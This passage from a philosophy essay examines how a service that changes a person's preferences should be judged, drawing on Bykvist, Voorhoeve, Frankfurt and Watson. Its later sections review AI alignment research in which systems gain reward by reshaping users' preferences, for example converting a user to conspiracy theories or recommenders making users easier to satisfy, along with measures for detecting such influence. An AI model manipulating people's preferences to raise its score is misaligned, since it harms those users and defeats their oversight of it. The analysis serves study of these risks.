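But people don't hold all their wants on this condition. Suppose the bachelor thinks marriage is sacred, and that its value doesn't depend on whether anybody wants it. If he learns that he would lose his enthusiasm, he can regard that as his own future failing without thinking any less of marriage. Bykvist thinks ideals characteristically work this way.

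The conflict facing the steward's client could remain even if all her wants were conditional in the way the bachelor's are. After a year of company, she would want a life of company on the condition that she would still want it while living it, and she would. After the lessons, the same would be true of the cello. In either case, she would know that both wants would last if she acted on them. Full information about her attitudes can remove a want that would disappear once satisfied, such as the bachelor's, but it would not remove either of hers.

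The third version defines ideal desires as those a person would have if she knew all the facts about value and cared only about what is objectively desirable. Every possible self would then want the same things. Bykvist objects that this makes the desires an "idle wheel", because the objective values determine what is good for her and her desires just follow them. Her preferences could not break ties between equally desirable lives either, since someone who cares only about objective desirability will be indifferent between them.

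He claims that nothing guarantees that suitably idealised desires will agree, not that they never do. This is a problem for the steward, who needs them to agree in this client's case. An objectivist will happily accept the third version, even with its redundant part. A subjectivist who accepts it gives up the view that the idealisation was supposed to improve.

### Relative values and actual preferences

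The quickest way to resolve a contradiction is to say that the conflicting claims are relative to different things. We could say that neither life is good for the villager relative to her attitudes in the village, and that both are good for her relative to her attitudes in the city. These claims are consistent, but Bykvist regards this solution as a last resort because it doesn't tell us what is good for her, only what is good relative to one set of attitudes or another. For the steward, relativising only restates the disagreement between the client's two later selves.

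Another approach gives authority to the preferences a person actually has. The word "actual" can work like "here", which refers to wherever the speaker is. On this reading, philosophy is better for the philosopher if she moves to Oxford, and fiddling is better for her if she moves to Sweden.

Bykvist finds two faults in this. First, it implies that a life can be better for a person even though it would not be better for her if she led it. While the unmarried person stays single, she prefers marriage, so marriage is better for her, but if she married, it would no longer be better. Second, a person can't use the standard to decide what to do. To find out which life is best for her, she first has to know which one she will choose, and if she already believes she will choose Oxford, she has nothing left to deliberate about.

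One repair counts a choice as right if, once the person had made it, its outcome would be at least as good as the alternatives. Bykvist points out that neither choice meets this condition in the unmarried person's dilemma. In the steward's case, both services meet it, so the condition counts either choice as right.

"Actual" can also be read rigidly, so that it always refers to the preferences people have in our world, even when we are discussing how things might have been. The verdict then no longer varies from one possible life to another. But the rigid reading gives no sensible account of people who might have existed and never did. A child whom a couple decided not to conceive, for example, has no actual preferences that could settle which of two lives would have been better for her. We would also have to judge every life a person might have led by the preferences she has now, however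 different she would have been. Bykvist thinks a preference-based theory then loses one of its main attractions, which is that it adapts to the person.

Rigidity doesn't help the steward decide, either. The client's actual later preferences depend on what the steward decides, so the steward would have to predict the decision in order to make it. Using only the preferences the client has before the year begins would avoid this, but it would fix the standard to an earlier time.

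### Giving every possible self a vote

The steward could add up each column instead of choosing one row, so that every possible self has some influence on the value of every life. If the steward leaves out the client's starting attitudes, the columns tie at 12 (4 + 8 for the cello and 9 + 3 for company). With those attitudes included, the cello wins by 18 to 17.

An example from Bykvist shows what is wrong with this. Suppose a person would rate one life 0 and another 20, whichever of the two she led. The second is clearly better for her. Now add a third possible life in which she would rate the first 50 and the second 5. If we simply add the ratings, the first life comes out ahead by 50 to 45, although she would still be indifferent to it while living it. Bykvist sees no reason why attitudes from the third life should affect the comparison, unless they are better informed or more rational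 than the others. Simple addition would also let a steward change the ranking of company and the cello merely by having a third service available.

He also rejects lowering the rating of a life for the regrets it would bring. Someone may be content with her career but regret that she never wrote a book that did justice to her ideas, and this regret seems to affect her well-being. But her attitude towards her life as a whole already covers the regret, so subtracting it separately would count it twice.

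### Comparing the diagonal

Bykvist's own proposal is to ignore everything off the diagonal. Life $i$ is better for a person than life $j$ if and only if

$$u_{i,i} > u_{j,j}$$

Each possible self counts, but only in assessing the life she would lead. In the village case, we compare the 0 for village life with the 6 for city life, so city life is better. The proposal keeps World-Bound Well-Being and rejects Dominance, and its verdicts don't depend on which life the person goes on to lead. He notes that Bricker seems to have suggested a similar principle in 1980, though without distinguishing between favouring a life and merely preferring it to another.

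The proposal needs comparisons between the attitudes of possible selves. These are easy when one self favours her life and the other is against hers, but harder when both favour the lives they lead. Bykvist answers that we make such comparisons all the time, for example when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also suggests finding something that each self is neutral about and comparing how strongly each prefers her own life to it.

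We can apply the proposal to the steward's client by treating her two futures as two whole lives and supposing that, in each, the attitudes she has after the year last for the rest of her life.

| | Life of cello practice | Life of company |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes in a life of cello practice | **8** | 3 |
| Attitudes in a life of company | 4 | **9** |

Company scores higher, by 9 to 8, whichever service the steward provides, as it does on Lin's view. The client's initial preference for the cello does not count, because she would not keep her current attitudes in either life.

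### Making someone easier to please

The result is stable, but the steward helped produce the numbers in the table. Suppose the steward could also spend the year teaching the client to love sorting buttons, and that by the end she would rate a life of sorting buttons 10, knowing everything she was missing. Sorting buttons would then rank above both company and the cello. Anyone who can shape a person's attitudes can therefore do well by this standard without improving anything else about that person's life.

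The verdict has some appeal. A person who would love her life is plausibly better off than she would be if she hated the same life, and a parent who raises a cheerful child has given the child something valuable. But the diagonal records only how strongly a person favours her life, regardless of why, so the steward can raise the number either by improving her life or by making her less demanding.

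Bykvist could respond to the button case in two ways. His grid contains only autonomous wants, so he could exclude the love of buttons if the steward had produced it by hypnosis. He also says that the diagonal settles which life is better at least when the lives are equally desirable objectively, and a life of sorting buttons may not be as desirable as a life of music. Either reply could be right. But the first needs an account of which ways of changing people leave them autonomous, and people acquire many of their best tastes through patient encouragement. The second relies on a judgement about the worth of sorting buttons that doesn't come from the client's attitudes. A stable comparison of attitudes therefore doesn't by itself protect the client from a steward who aims to lower her standards.

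### Changes within one life

Treating the client's futures as two whole lives also hides how she changes during each of them. The steward's case raises two questions that Bykvist expressly left open in 2007: what to do when a person's preferences conflict across time, and how to evaluate creating new preferences and then satisfying them.

In 2022, Bykvist analysed conflicts across time using a grid whose rows and columns are periods of one life. In one example, a person favours her adventurous youth to degree 4 while she is young, and her quiet old age to degree 2 while she is old. At each age, she prefers the period she is in. Bykvist again compares the diagonal, which shows how much she favours each period while living it, and concludes that she was better off when young. He counts it as an advantage that a period can be good for someone only if it appeals to her at the time, and that periods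 remain comparable even if a child can't imagine old age and an old woman can't remember childhood.

Attitudes towards other periods still matter on this account, but only to the value of the whole life. If someone with a miserable childhood hopes for a fulfilling future and gets it, her life goes better because she has what she always wanted, but her childhood was no less miserable. An author who falls into a coma just before her life's work is published is no better off during the coma, but her life goes better because the project succeeded. On this view, the client's wish at the start to become a cellist could count in favour of the lessons even if she later lost interest. Bykvist doesn't say how much such a wish should count, but he lists considerations that might bear on it, including how long the person had the wish and how it arose. The 9 to 8 result could therefore change once the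 client's starting attitudes are counted.

Moreno doubts that attitudes towards other periods can be kept out of a period's value. In her version of the same example, a young woman rates her adventurous youth 10 and her quiet old age −5, but when old she rates them −3 and 7. We might ask how well off she is when young, which depends on everything she cares about at the time, and get 10 − 5 = 5. Or we might ask how good her youth is for her overall, counting her later view of it too, and get 10 − 3 = 7. The corresponding figures for old age are 4 and 2, so both methods give a lifetime total of 9. Moreno thinks both questions are legitimate, and that counting only the woman's rating of each period while she is living it, which gives 10 and 7, answers neither.

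Moreno attributes the appeal of the diagonal to an ambiguity. A young person who loves grapes may say that she favours having grapes in old age when she means only that she would enjoy some now. If her older self dislikes grapes, the two don't really disagree, and each can be left to judge her own time. But if the young woman does care what happens to her older self, Moreno sees no good reason to disregard this when assessing how well off the young woman is.

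The steward should therefore find out what the client means by preferring the cello before the year begins. The client may only mean that an evening of practice appeals to her slightly more now, in which case little is lost if her feelings change. Or she may want to become a cellist, and would think it a pity if she became someone who no longer cared. The steward can't tell which she means from her ratings of 6 and 5.

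### Present wants or future ones

An argument by Voorhoeve in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* centres on people who care about what they will come to want. He wanted a measure of welfare that a government could use in a society whose members disagree about the good life. One candidate, taken from Richard Arneson, is how far a person has satisfied the preferences she would have on her own behalf after ideal deliberation with full information.

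Voorhoeve distinguishes a person's limited preferences, which rank situations while her tastes and values stay the same, from her extended preferences, which also rank different tastes and values she might have. Two gourmands who enjoy exactly the same dishes have the same limited preferences about food, but their extended preferences differ if one would gladly give up his taste for fine dining to gain a taste for music and the other would not.

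He thinks extended preferences should count because most serious commitments involve them. Someone devoted to ending world poverty wants to go on wanting it to end, and a loving partner takes steps to keep the love alive. A person who ranked her possible wants only by how easily she could satisfy them would have no commitments of this kind. This helps explain the unease about the buttons. The client may now care about music or friendship in a way that includes wanting to go on caring, and the steward's scheme would replace that attitude like any other.

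The measure still works when only a person's limited preferences change. Voorhoeve imagines a hedonist who plans a birthday dinner in a fish restaurant but would rather have steak when the day comes. She still ranks tastes and meals by the pleasure they bring, so that ranking can settle which dinner would be better. The difficulty arises when extended preferences change, as the client's do.

Voorhoeve's main example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker. In Voorhoeve's method, a person scores each combination of a situation and a set of preferences from 0, for the one they consider worst, to 1, for the one they consider best. The person's preferences over gambles determine the scores in between. As an artist, Paul gives his present life 0.8, because he would be indifferent between keeping it and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best combination and a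 20 per cent chance of the worst. He gives life as a successful banker with a banker's values 0.3. If he became that banker, he would give the same life 1.

One method scores each life by the preferences Paul would have in it. His life as an artist scores 0.8 and his life as a banker scores 1, so by this method becoming a banker makes him better off. But Paul the artist disagrees, and the method gives no weight to his interest in remaining someone who cares about art. It would even rank whatever helped turn him into a banker above whatever helped him stay an artist. This is another form of Bykvist's comparison, and for the steward's client it favours company.

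The other method is to judge every life by the preferences Paul has now, as an artist. The comparison is then between 0.8 and 0.3, so becoming a banker makes him worse off. This respects his present interest in shaping his future self. But suppose he becomes a banker anyway, without coercion or deception, and later has a chance to recover his old values. The method implies that changing back would do him good, even though he has abandoned those values and thinks his life couldn't be better.

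A combination of the two methods has some of the faults of each. Voorhoeve considers an average of a person's preferences, weighted by how long he has them. If Paul were an artist for 30 years and then a banker for 10, evening classes in art appreciation would count as good for him during his years as a banker, even though he saw no value in them then. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, also asks how past, present and future values might be combined. Bykvist's allowance for wishes about other times is also a compromise, so it has some of both faults.

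The dilemma is persuasive, but it shows only that every measure based on preferences has a drawback. A small amount of both faults might be tolerable, and one measure might still do much better than another. The figures also depend on how the scale is set. Comparing 0.8 with 1 assumes that the best life by an artist's standards and the best life by a banker's standards are equally good for the people who lead them. On that scale, someone whose highest ambition was to sort buttons would reach 1 by sorting them, even if she felt only mild satisfaction. Bykvist's comparison of how strongly people favour their lives at least avoids that problem.

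### Measuring welfare by a list of goods

Voorhoeve suggests replacing the preference measure with a list of goods that people with very different values can recognise as important in a good life. The list would include health, leisure and wealth, as well as broad categories that people fill in differently, such as developing one's capacities, living as one wants with family and friends, and succeeding in one's main endeavours. Because of the dilemma, he adds whatever generally enables people to keep or develop the tastes, values and aims they want to have.

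The standard objection to a single list with one set of weights is that it fails to respect each person's own view of her good. Voorhoeve replies that those who object assume some other measure fully respects that view, but the preference measure can't do so once extended preferences change. A list that draws on many views of the good life may then be as close as we can get. This reply answers anyone who claims that the preference measure is perfect, but it doesn't show that the list is better. Many people's deepest values change little from year to year, and while those values are stable, the preference measure may follow their own view much more closely than a common list would.

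The list helps the steward most in ruling out the worst services. Sorting buttons does little to develop the client's capacities, and a year designed to make her stop caring about everything else would damage her ability to keep the values she wants. She might love the result, but that would not make up for these losses. The list would also give the steward a reason to keep some cello practice in a year of company, so that she could return to the cello if she wished.

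The list is much less help in choosing between the cello and company. Lessons develop a capacity and company provides friends, so the list needs weights to show which matters more. If the weights come from the client's own attitudes, they will change with the service. Otherwise the steward must again rely on an outside judge, whose ranking the client may reject. "Success in one's main endeavours" raises the same difficulty, since the year will help determine what her main endeavours are.

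A government faces a further problem, because it can change what people agree to put on the list. Items are on the list because people with different values agree on them. One steward with one client cannot change that agreement, but a government that runs the schools for two generations can change what a whole population values.

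## Earlier preferences, and those a person would have had without the service

The steward can get a fixed standard from a version of the client unaffected by the service. This could be the client as she was when the service began, or as she would be now if the steward had never been involved. Anchoring means idealising one of these versions and judging the service by that version's ranking.

Let $s_\varnothing$ be the state the client would have reached by the end of the year without the steward. The two anchored standards are $I(s_0)$, which uses her state at the start, and $I(s_\varnothing)$. Both pass the invariance test by construction, but passing it doesn't show that either standard's ranking should have any authority over the client's life now.

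The client's earlier preferences can also differ from those she would have had without the steward. Suppose a neighbour would otherwise have drawn her into a lively group of friends, and her informed ratings would have changed as a result.

| The client | Life of cello practice | Life of company |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 5 |
| After a year without the steward | 5 | 7 |
| After a year of company | 4 | 9 |
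| After a year of lessons | 8 | 3 |

The client at the start favours the cello, and the client who never had a steward favours company.

### Judging by the client at the start

The best argument for using the client's earlier ranking to judge how well she was served is that the steward cannot improve the result by changing what she wants. Teaching the client to love sorting buttons would gain the steward nothing, because she presumably rated that life low at the start of the year, and nothing that happens during the year can raise that rating. Using the earlier ranking also protects her commitments. If she wanted at the start to go on caring about music, that want still counts even if the steward talks her out of it.

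An earlier preference has a further claim to be followed when the person formed it in anticipation of the later one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells the assistant to disregard this and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues think it may be unclear which request the assistant should follow, but Alice did foresee the temptation and leave an instruction for dealing with it. The steward's client preferred the cello by one point but never asked the steward to overrule what she might later want.

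One objection is that the earlier self's preferences would override those of someone who has since learned and grown. Idealising the earlier preferences answers part of this objection, because the informed client at the start already knows every fact she would learn during the year. But practice, illness, love and age also change people, and not only by teaching them facts. A man of fifty would find it odd if his wife judged his career by what he wanted at eighteen, however well informed he was then.

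The choice of moment is also arbitrary. The service begins in January, but the client's preferences then are no more truly hers than those she had in October. Her preference for the cello is so slight that a good party in the last week of December might reverse it. A steward who could decide when the service officially began could first spend the autumn taking her to parties to change that preference.

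Updating the anchor every January would keep it current, but the previous year's service would then partly shape each year's standard. After a year of lessons, the client prefers the cello by five points, so the steward renews the lessons. If the steward had mistakenly begun with company instead, the steward would renew that under the same rule.

### Judging by the client who never had a steward

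The second standard, what the client would have wanted without the service, allows for growth. If she would have lost interest in the cello anyway, the steward need not keep serving that interest. The steward still can't gain by changing her preferences, because the standard includes only changes that would have happened without the steward.

But a life without the steward still contains many other influences, such as advertising, friends and luck. In the client's case, the anchor favours company only because of the neighbour. Suppose the neighbour would have moved away in February, and the client would then have noticed a poster for a music school and come to prefer the cello. Which evenings are good for her would then depend on whether a neighbour would have moved away, even though that neighbour may never have spoken to her in her actual life. It is hard to see why the neighbour's influence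 should have more authority than the steward's, especially as the steward was at least trying to do her good.

The preferences a person would have had without the service become a less plausible standard for their interests the longer the service lasts. After forty years of marriage, a wife might wonder whether moving to the coast would be good for her husband. If they had never met, he might now live in another country and love quite different things. The preferences he would have had in that case have little bearing on the move, and there may be no definite fact about what they would have been. The standard is much more plausible for a service that lasts a few weeks, but over a few weeks those preferences will usually match the ones the client had at the start.

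### A model in which the service changes the score

The fullest formal treatment of these anchors comes from research on AI. In a standard model of decision-making, a system chooses a policy, which is a rule for selecting actions, and a fixed reward function scores each step. The best policy has the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. At time $t$ the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and $R_{\theta_t}$ gives the scores the person would assign in that state. The system's action affects both the world and the person's next cognitive state. Because the person can score the same step differently in different states, somebody has to decide which state's scores to use.

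In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two selves score the system's actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system runs for five days, and Bob starts in his natural state.

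- If the system does nothing, Bob remains as he is and the total is 5 × 10 = 50.
- If the system shows him conspiracy theories every day, and each day counts as Bob would score it that day, the total is −100 + (4 × 100) = 300.
- If the Bob who existed at the start scores those same five days of conspiracy theories, the total is 5 × −100 = −500.
- If the Bob who exists at the end scores them, the total is 5 × 100 = 500.

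Scoring each day by the preferences Bob has that day therefore favours converting him over a long enough period. Over two days, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0, but over three days converting him wins by 100 to 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases where there are two selves and the change can't be reversed. If the average long-run score after the change is higher than the best average available without it, the best policy over a long enough period is to change the person. A steward with a longer contract likewise has more time to make up the points lost in changing the client.

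One might reply that Bob's natural self should score becoming a conspiracy theorist at −1,000 if it is really so bad for him. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the escalation would never end.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose scores count, each of which defines a system's alignment with a person differently. They test these definitions on several examples. In one, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he is a poet, he will dislike it.

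| Notion | Whose scores count | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert him | Push him towards poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him towards poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step if the system had done nothing | Leave him alone | Push him towards poetry |
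| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how the person develops | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person at the present step, ignoring all later ones | Leave him alone | Push him towards poetry |
| Privileged reward | One self chosen as the correct one | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each of whom must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

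Six of the eight can permit influence that the person would reject. Final reward is the most permissive, because it counts only the preferences the person has after the system has finished changing them. Real-time reward resembles Bykvist's comparison of each life by the attitudes held while living it, and it can recommend a change that nobody wants. In a case constructed by Carroll and colleagues, both of a person's selves would rather the system did nothing, but one of them gives higher scores to everything, so real-time reward keeps the person in that state. Myopic reward rules out long-term schemes, but a single step can still do harm, as when an exaggerated headline gets a reader to click but may leave them disillusioned the next day.

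Initial reward is based on Derek's earlier preferences, and natural shifts reward on those he would have had without the assistant. Left alone, he would keep his ambition to be a poet, so both standards count becoming one as a success and favour pushing him towards poetry. But the only way to achieve it turns him into someone who hates the result, and the assistant goes on encouraging him to write because his new preferences don't count. Anchoring prevents the assistant from gaining by altering the standard, but the assistant may still have to change Derek to do well by the original standard.

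The anchors differ if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the service begins. Under initial reward, the system should keep him one, and convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Natural shifts reward does better, because Bob would have recovered if the system had done nothing. But it can't help someone who would not have recovered alone. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who consults a therapy chatbot while endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that follows his initial preferences will encourage those patterns, and so will one that follows natural shifts reward if Charlie would have gone on endorsing them without therapy.

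Accounts of idealised preference are a form of privileged reward, since they choose one improved self and judge outcomes by that self's preferences. Carroll and colleagues don't object to this if the chosen self leads to good behaviour, but they think the right one is very hard to identify. Derek's case also shows that satisfying the chosen self's preferences can require turning the actual person into someone else.

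The other two notions, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, avoid unwanted influence by making the system overly cautious. Constrained real-time reward forbids any departure from the person's natural development, which in most of the examples leaves inaction as the only option. ParetoUD requires a policy to have "unambiguous desirability" (UD), meaning that every self the person could become finds it at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that qualify, it selects one that cannot be improved for any self without making it worse for another.

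ParetoUD does allow some help. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor thinks remaining stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. The steward's client is in the same position if she would rate an empty year below both lives in all of her states. ParetoUD would then let the steward provide either lessons or company, but would not determine which. Where a person's selves are more divided, any one of them has a veto, so a teacher could not argue a pupil out of a conspiracy theory if the pupil's present self would rather keep it.

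Another example in the paper has exactly the same structure and scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want the nudge. Once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the system to convert Bob. No rule based only on the scores and how they change can give both verdicts. This counts against relying on either anchor alone, because each would rule out nudging Diana for the same reason that it rules out converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either favour inaction or make contested judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

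### Natural drift as a baseline

The second anchor, what a person would have wanted without the service, was used earlier as a warning signal. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies the systems that choose which posts or videos people see. Such a system can increase engagement by making users easier to satisfy. The paper first proposes flagging any departure from a user's initial preferences, an approach it calls "very crude". Because people's preferences change anyway, it also proposes a comparison with "natural preference shifts", the changes a user would undergo without the recommender. Ideally, this comparison would assume an omniscient user. In practice, the paper uses a recommender that picks items at random as a substitute for having no recommender.

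The measure is how much more a user now values the items they chose than they would have after natural drift. For the steward's client, a year of company scores 9 − 7 = 2 and a year of lessons scores 8 − 5 = 3. Training her to love sorting buttons would score 9 if she would otherwise have rated that life 1. The measure is good at identifying cases like the button training but is a poor guide to choosing between lessons and company, and the 2022 paper doesn't propose using it that way. A high score is a reason to investigate, and the paper accepts that some of the policies the measure penalises may be safe.

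In a simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement did 35 per cent worse on this measure than a short-sighted one. The short-sighted one did 40 per cent worse than a recommender with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. The experiment shows that designers can use the measure to tell recommenders apart, but because the users were simulated, it cannot show that natural drift is good for anybody.

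*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) builds a related idea into the system's goal. In its simplest example, a person stands on a short path, and an agent could push the person into the river to get past. The method scores the agent's choices as though the person had stayed on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way round. A designer can treat a person's preferences the same way. This removes the incentive to change someone's preferences as a means to an end, but the agent may still change them by accident, so Carroll and colleagues count accidental changes as influence too.

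All of these methods need someone to specify the baseline beforehand. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes an agent that learns its goal by asking a parent. A standard agent asks the father because he is closer, although the mother's answer is the correct one. An agent with a "counterfactual" design learns to ask the mother, but its designers first have to define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. "No service" also needs a definition. Social media researchers have compared platforms' algorithms with a chronological feed, another recommender, random selection and no platform at all, and they still dispute which baseline is appropriate.

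Natural drift now serves mainly as a measure of how far a system has moved people. Carroll and colleagues (2024) still define influence by comparison with inaction, but they reject natural drift as a complete account of what a system should aim at. Experimenters can also leave natural drift out. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a randomised study over 20 daily sessions that mainly compares relationship-seeking AI with relationship-avoiding AI. Such a comparison can show which version shifts preferences more, but not how far either moves people from where they would otherwise have been.

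### Judging by the client at the end

The baseline also survives in a framework that looks to the opposite end of the service. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably help to form people's preferences, so designers should govern this influence rather than try to eliminate it. One of their conditions is "reflective endorsement". It considers a whole course of events $\tau$ from the standpoint of the person's final preference state $\theta_T$, and measures how dissatisfied the person is with it. A policy is acceptable only if

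$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the amount of dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

In the steward's case, let the client's dissatisfaction be the number of points by which she prefers the life she didn't get, or zero if she prefers the one she got. She ends up preferring whichever life she got, so her dissatisfaction is zero and both services pass, however strict the steward is. If the steward instead ranked the two lives by her final state, switching the service would reverse the ranking. The score therefore fails the invariance test, and the button-sorting scheme would also get a perfect score.

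Besides this score, Kanwal and Tran require that a system should not worsen factual errors that shape preferences, that a person's immediate wants, goals and deeper values should not conflict too much, and that the system should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. The first two requirements don't help choose between the client's two possible lives, because she has made no factual mistake and either set of later preferences may be coherent. Keeping her options open might lead the steward to mix some practice with some company.

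Their condition of "bounded influence" can separate them. It limits how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences from where they would have been under a chosen baseline. A simple version adds up the differences in the client's two ratings at the end of the year and allows a total of up to 5.

| Baseline | Distance after company | Distance after lessons | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
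| The client's ratings at the start (6 and 5) | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Lessons |
| Her ratings without the steward (5 and 7) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Company |

With either baseline, the additional condition makes the framework stable in this case, so the steward gets the same answer before and after the year. It does this by fixing a baseline, and the answer depends on which baseline is chosen.

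Kanwal and Tran say that the choice of baseline depends on the setting. For an educational system, the right comparison might be a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences are part of a pattern of addiction, discrimination or violence. Among the permitted policies, they would have the system choose the one it estimates will produce the most well-being, which they take to include the satisfaction of preferences. If both lessons and company were permitted, the steward would still have to decide whose preferences to use in the estimate.

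### Changes that information does not explain

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain why better information doesn't remove the need for that decision. They regard informed preferences as a partial solution. If someone's preferences change only because they learn about the world or discover what they like, an assistant can aim at what the person would want after learning these things. It could even work out what the person would want after thinking harder.

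But preferences also change through drift, through transformation and through people's own efforts, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the resulting preferences are no more informed or rational than the ones they replace. The client's love of the cello after a year of lessons is an example, since she already knew the facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that combining her preferences from different times would treat her as a collection of moments instead of one person with a life to lead.

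They suggest that an assistant should instead follow an ideal of good assistance. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what someone values and recognises that some choices are hard. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It also lets the person's values develop in acceptable ways, without manipulating or restricting them. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open which ways are acceptable, and the cases of Diana and Bob show how important that question is.

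A steward who followed the advice would describe both years to the client in January and let her choose, and she would choose the cello by a single point. In practice, this gives the final say to the client as she is in January. But the reason to defer to her is that it is her life to plan, and company could still be better for her.

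## Endorsing one's own wants on reflection

A steward who lets the client choose in January can also ask whether she approves of the wants behind her choice. A person reflectively endorses a want when they approve of having it after thinking about it and where it came from. The actual person gives this approval, whereas an idealised preference belongs to an imagined, improved version of the person, whom nobody can consult.

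Reflective endorsement and idealised preference can conflict. Railton's traveller Lonnie might think over his craving for milk and approve of it, although his informed self would want him to want clear fluids. A smoker who knows every relevant fact might still want cigarettes but wish he didn't.

An ideal adviser ranks lives, while endorsement separates the wants a person approves of from those they would rather not have. If only endorsed wants counted towards the client's interests, the steward would not serve her any better by creating cravings in her that she despised.

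### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this kind of approval in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving ever to make him take the drug. Most people also want the desires they approve of to move them to act, which Frankfurt calls having a second-order volition.

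Frankfurt compares addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain, but he always gives in. Frankfurt thinks it still makes sense for him to say that a force other than his own moves him, because he has identified himself with the desire to refrain. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. His will isn't free, since the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to, but he takes the drug freely because he is acting on the desire he wants to act on.

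In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that somebody else deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He says that both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for the light coming on. Frankfurt could accept this because his theory is about freedom and responsibility, but it is a more serious problem for anyone who uses endorsement to judge how well somebody has been served. The version of Parfit's drug that makes people glad to be addicts would turn everyone injected with it into a willing addict.

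### Whether a higher want has more authority

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why second-order volitions should have any special authority. They are desires too, so they only add another desire to the conflict. The unwilling addict might not care whether his wish to be moved by the desire to refrain prevails over his other wishes. A third-order desire would not help, because he might not care about that one either.

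Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He held that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson replied that refusing to go any higher is arbitrary. Peeters writes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

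Watson instead distinguished desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet while seeing nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say define a good and defensible life, if they were calm and not deceiving themselves. People judge everything else by their values. They can reject some values only by relying on others, and they can't step back from all of them at once.

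This explains the authority of endorsement better than a hierarchy of desires does, but a steward can still influence what the client endorses. A year of lessons can change what she thinks worthwhile as well as what she feels like doing. Watson raised this problem in his introduction to the 1982 anthology, where he asked whether the citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions. He admitted in a footnote that the problem applied equally to his own account.

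Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), argues that the authority comes from reflection itself. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They answer from what she calls a practical identity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as a point of view that guides reflection on values and expresses part of a person's self-concept. A woman who thinks of herself as a musician has a reason to practise, and one who thinks of herself as a friend has a reason to turn up when she said she would. Korsgaard allows that some practical identities have no fundamental moral worth, but the most general one, a person's identity as a moral being among others, gives everyone the same duties.

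After a year of lessons, the client may endorse practising because she now sees herself as a cellist, whereas after a year of company she may see herself mainly as a friend. In either case, her endorsement gives her a reason to go on as she is, but it rests on an identity that the steward supplied. She would keep her moral identity either way, and it might rule out betraying a friend for a place in an orchestra, but it doesn't determine how she should spend her evenings.

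### How a service can produce the approval too

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that people's second-order preferences often change in tandem with their first-order ones. Someone who values a childless life may adopt a child, come to prefer being a parent, and come to prefer having a parent's preferences as well. The possibility of such joint changes leads to the problem of induced endorsement:

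1. A service can change a person's attitude towards a want as well as the want itself.
2. If a service changes the two together so that they fit, the person will approve of the want on reflection.
3. The person might also have approved of the same want if it had arisen without the service.
4. An approval that would be present in either case cannot show which case is the actual one.
5. A person's present endorsement of a want therefore cannot show that the service did not produce it.

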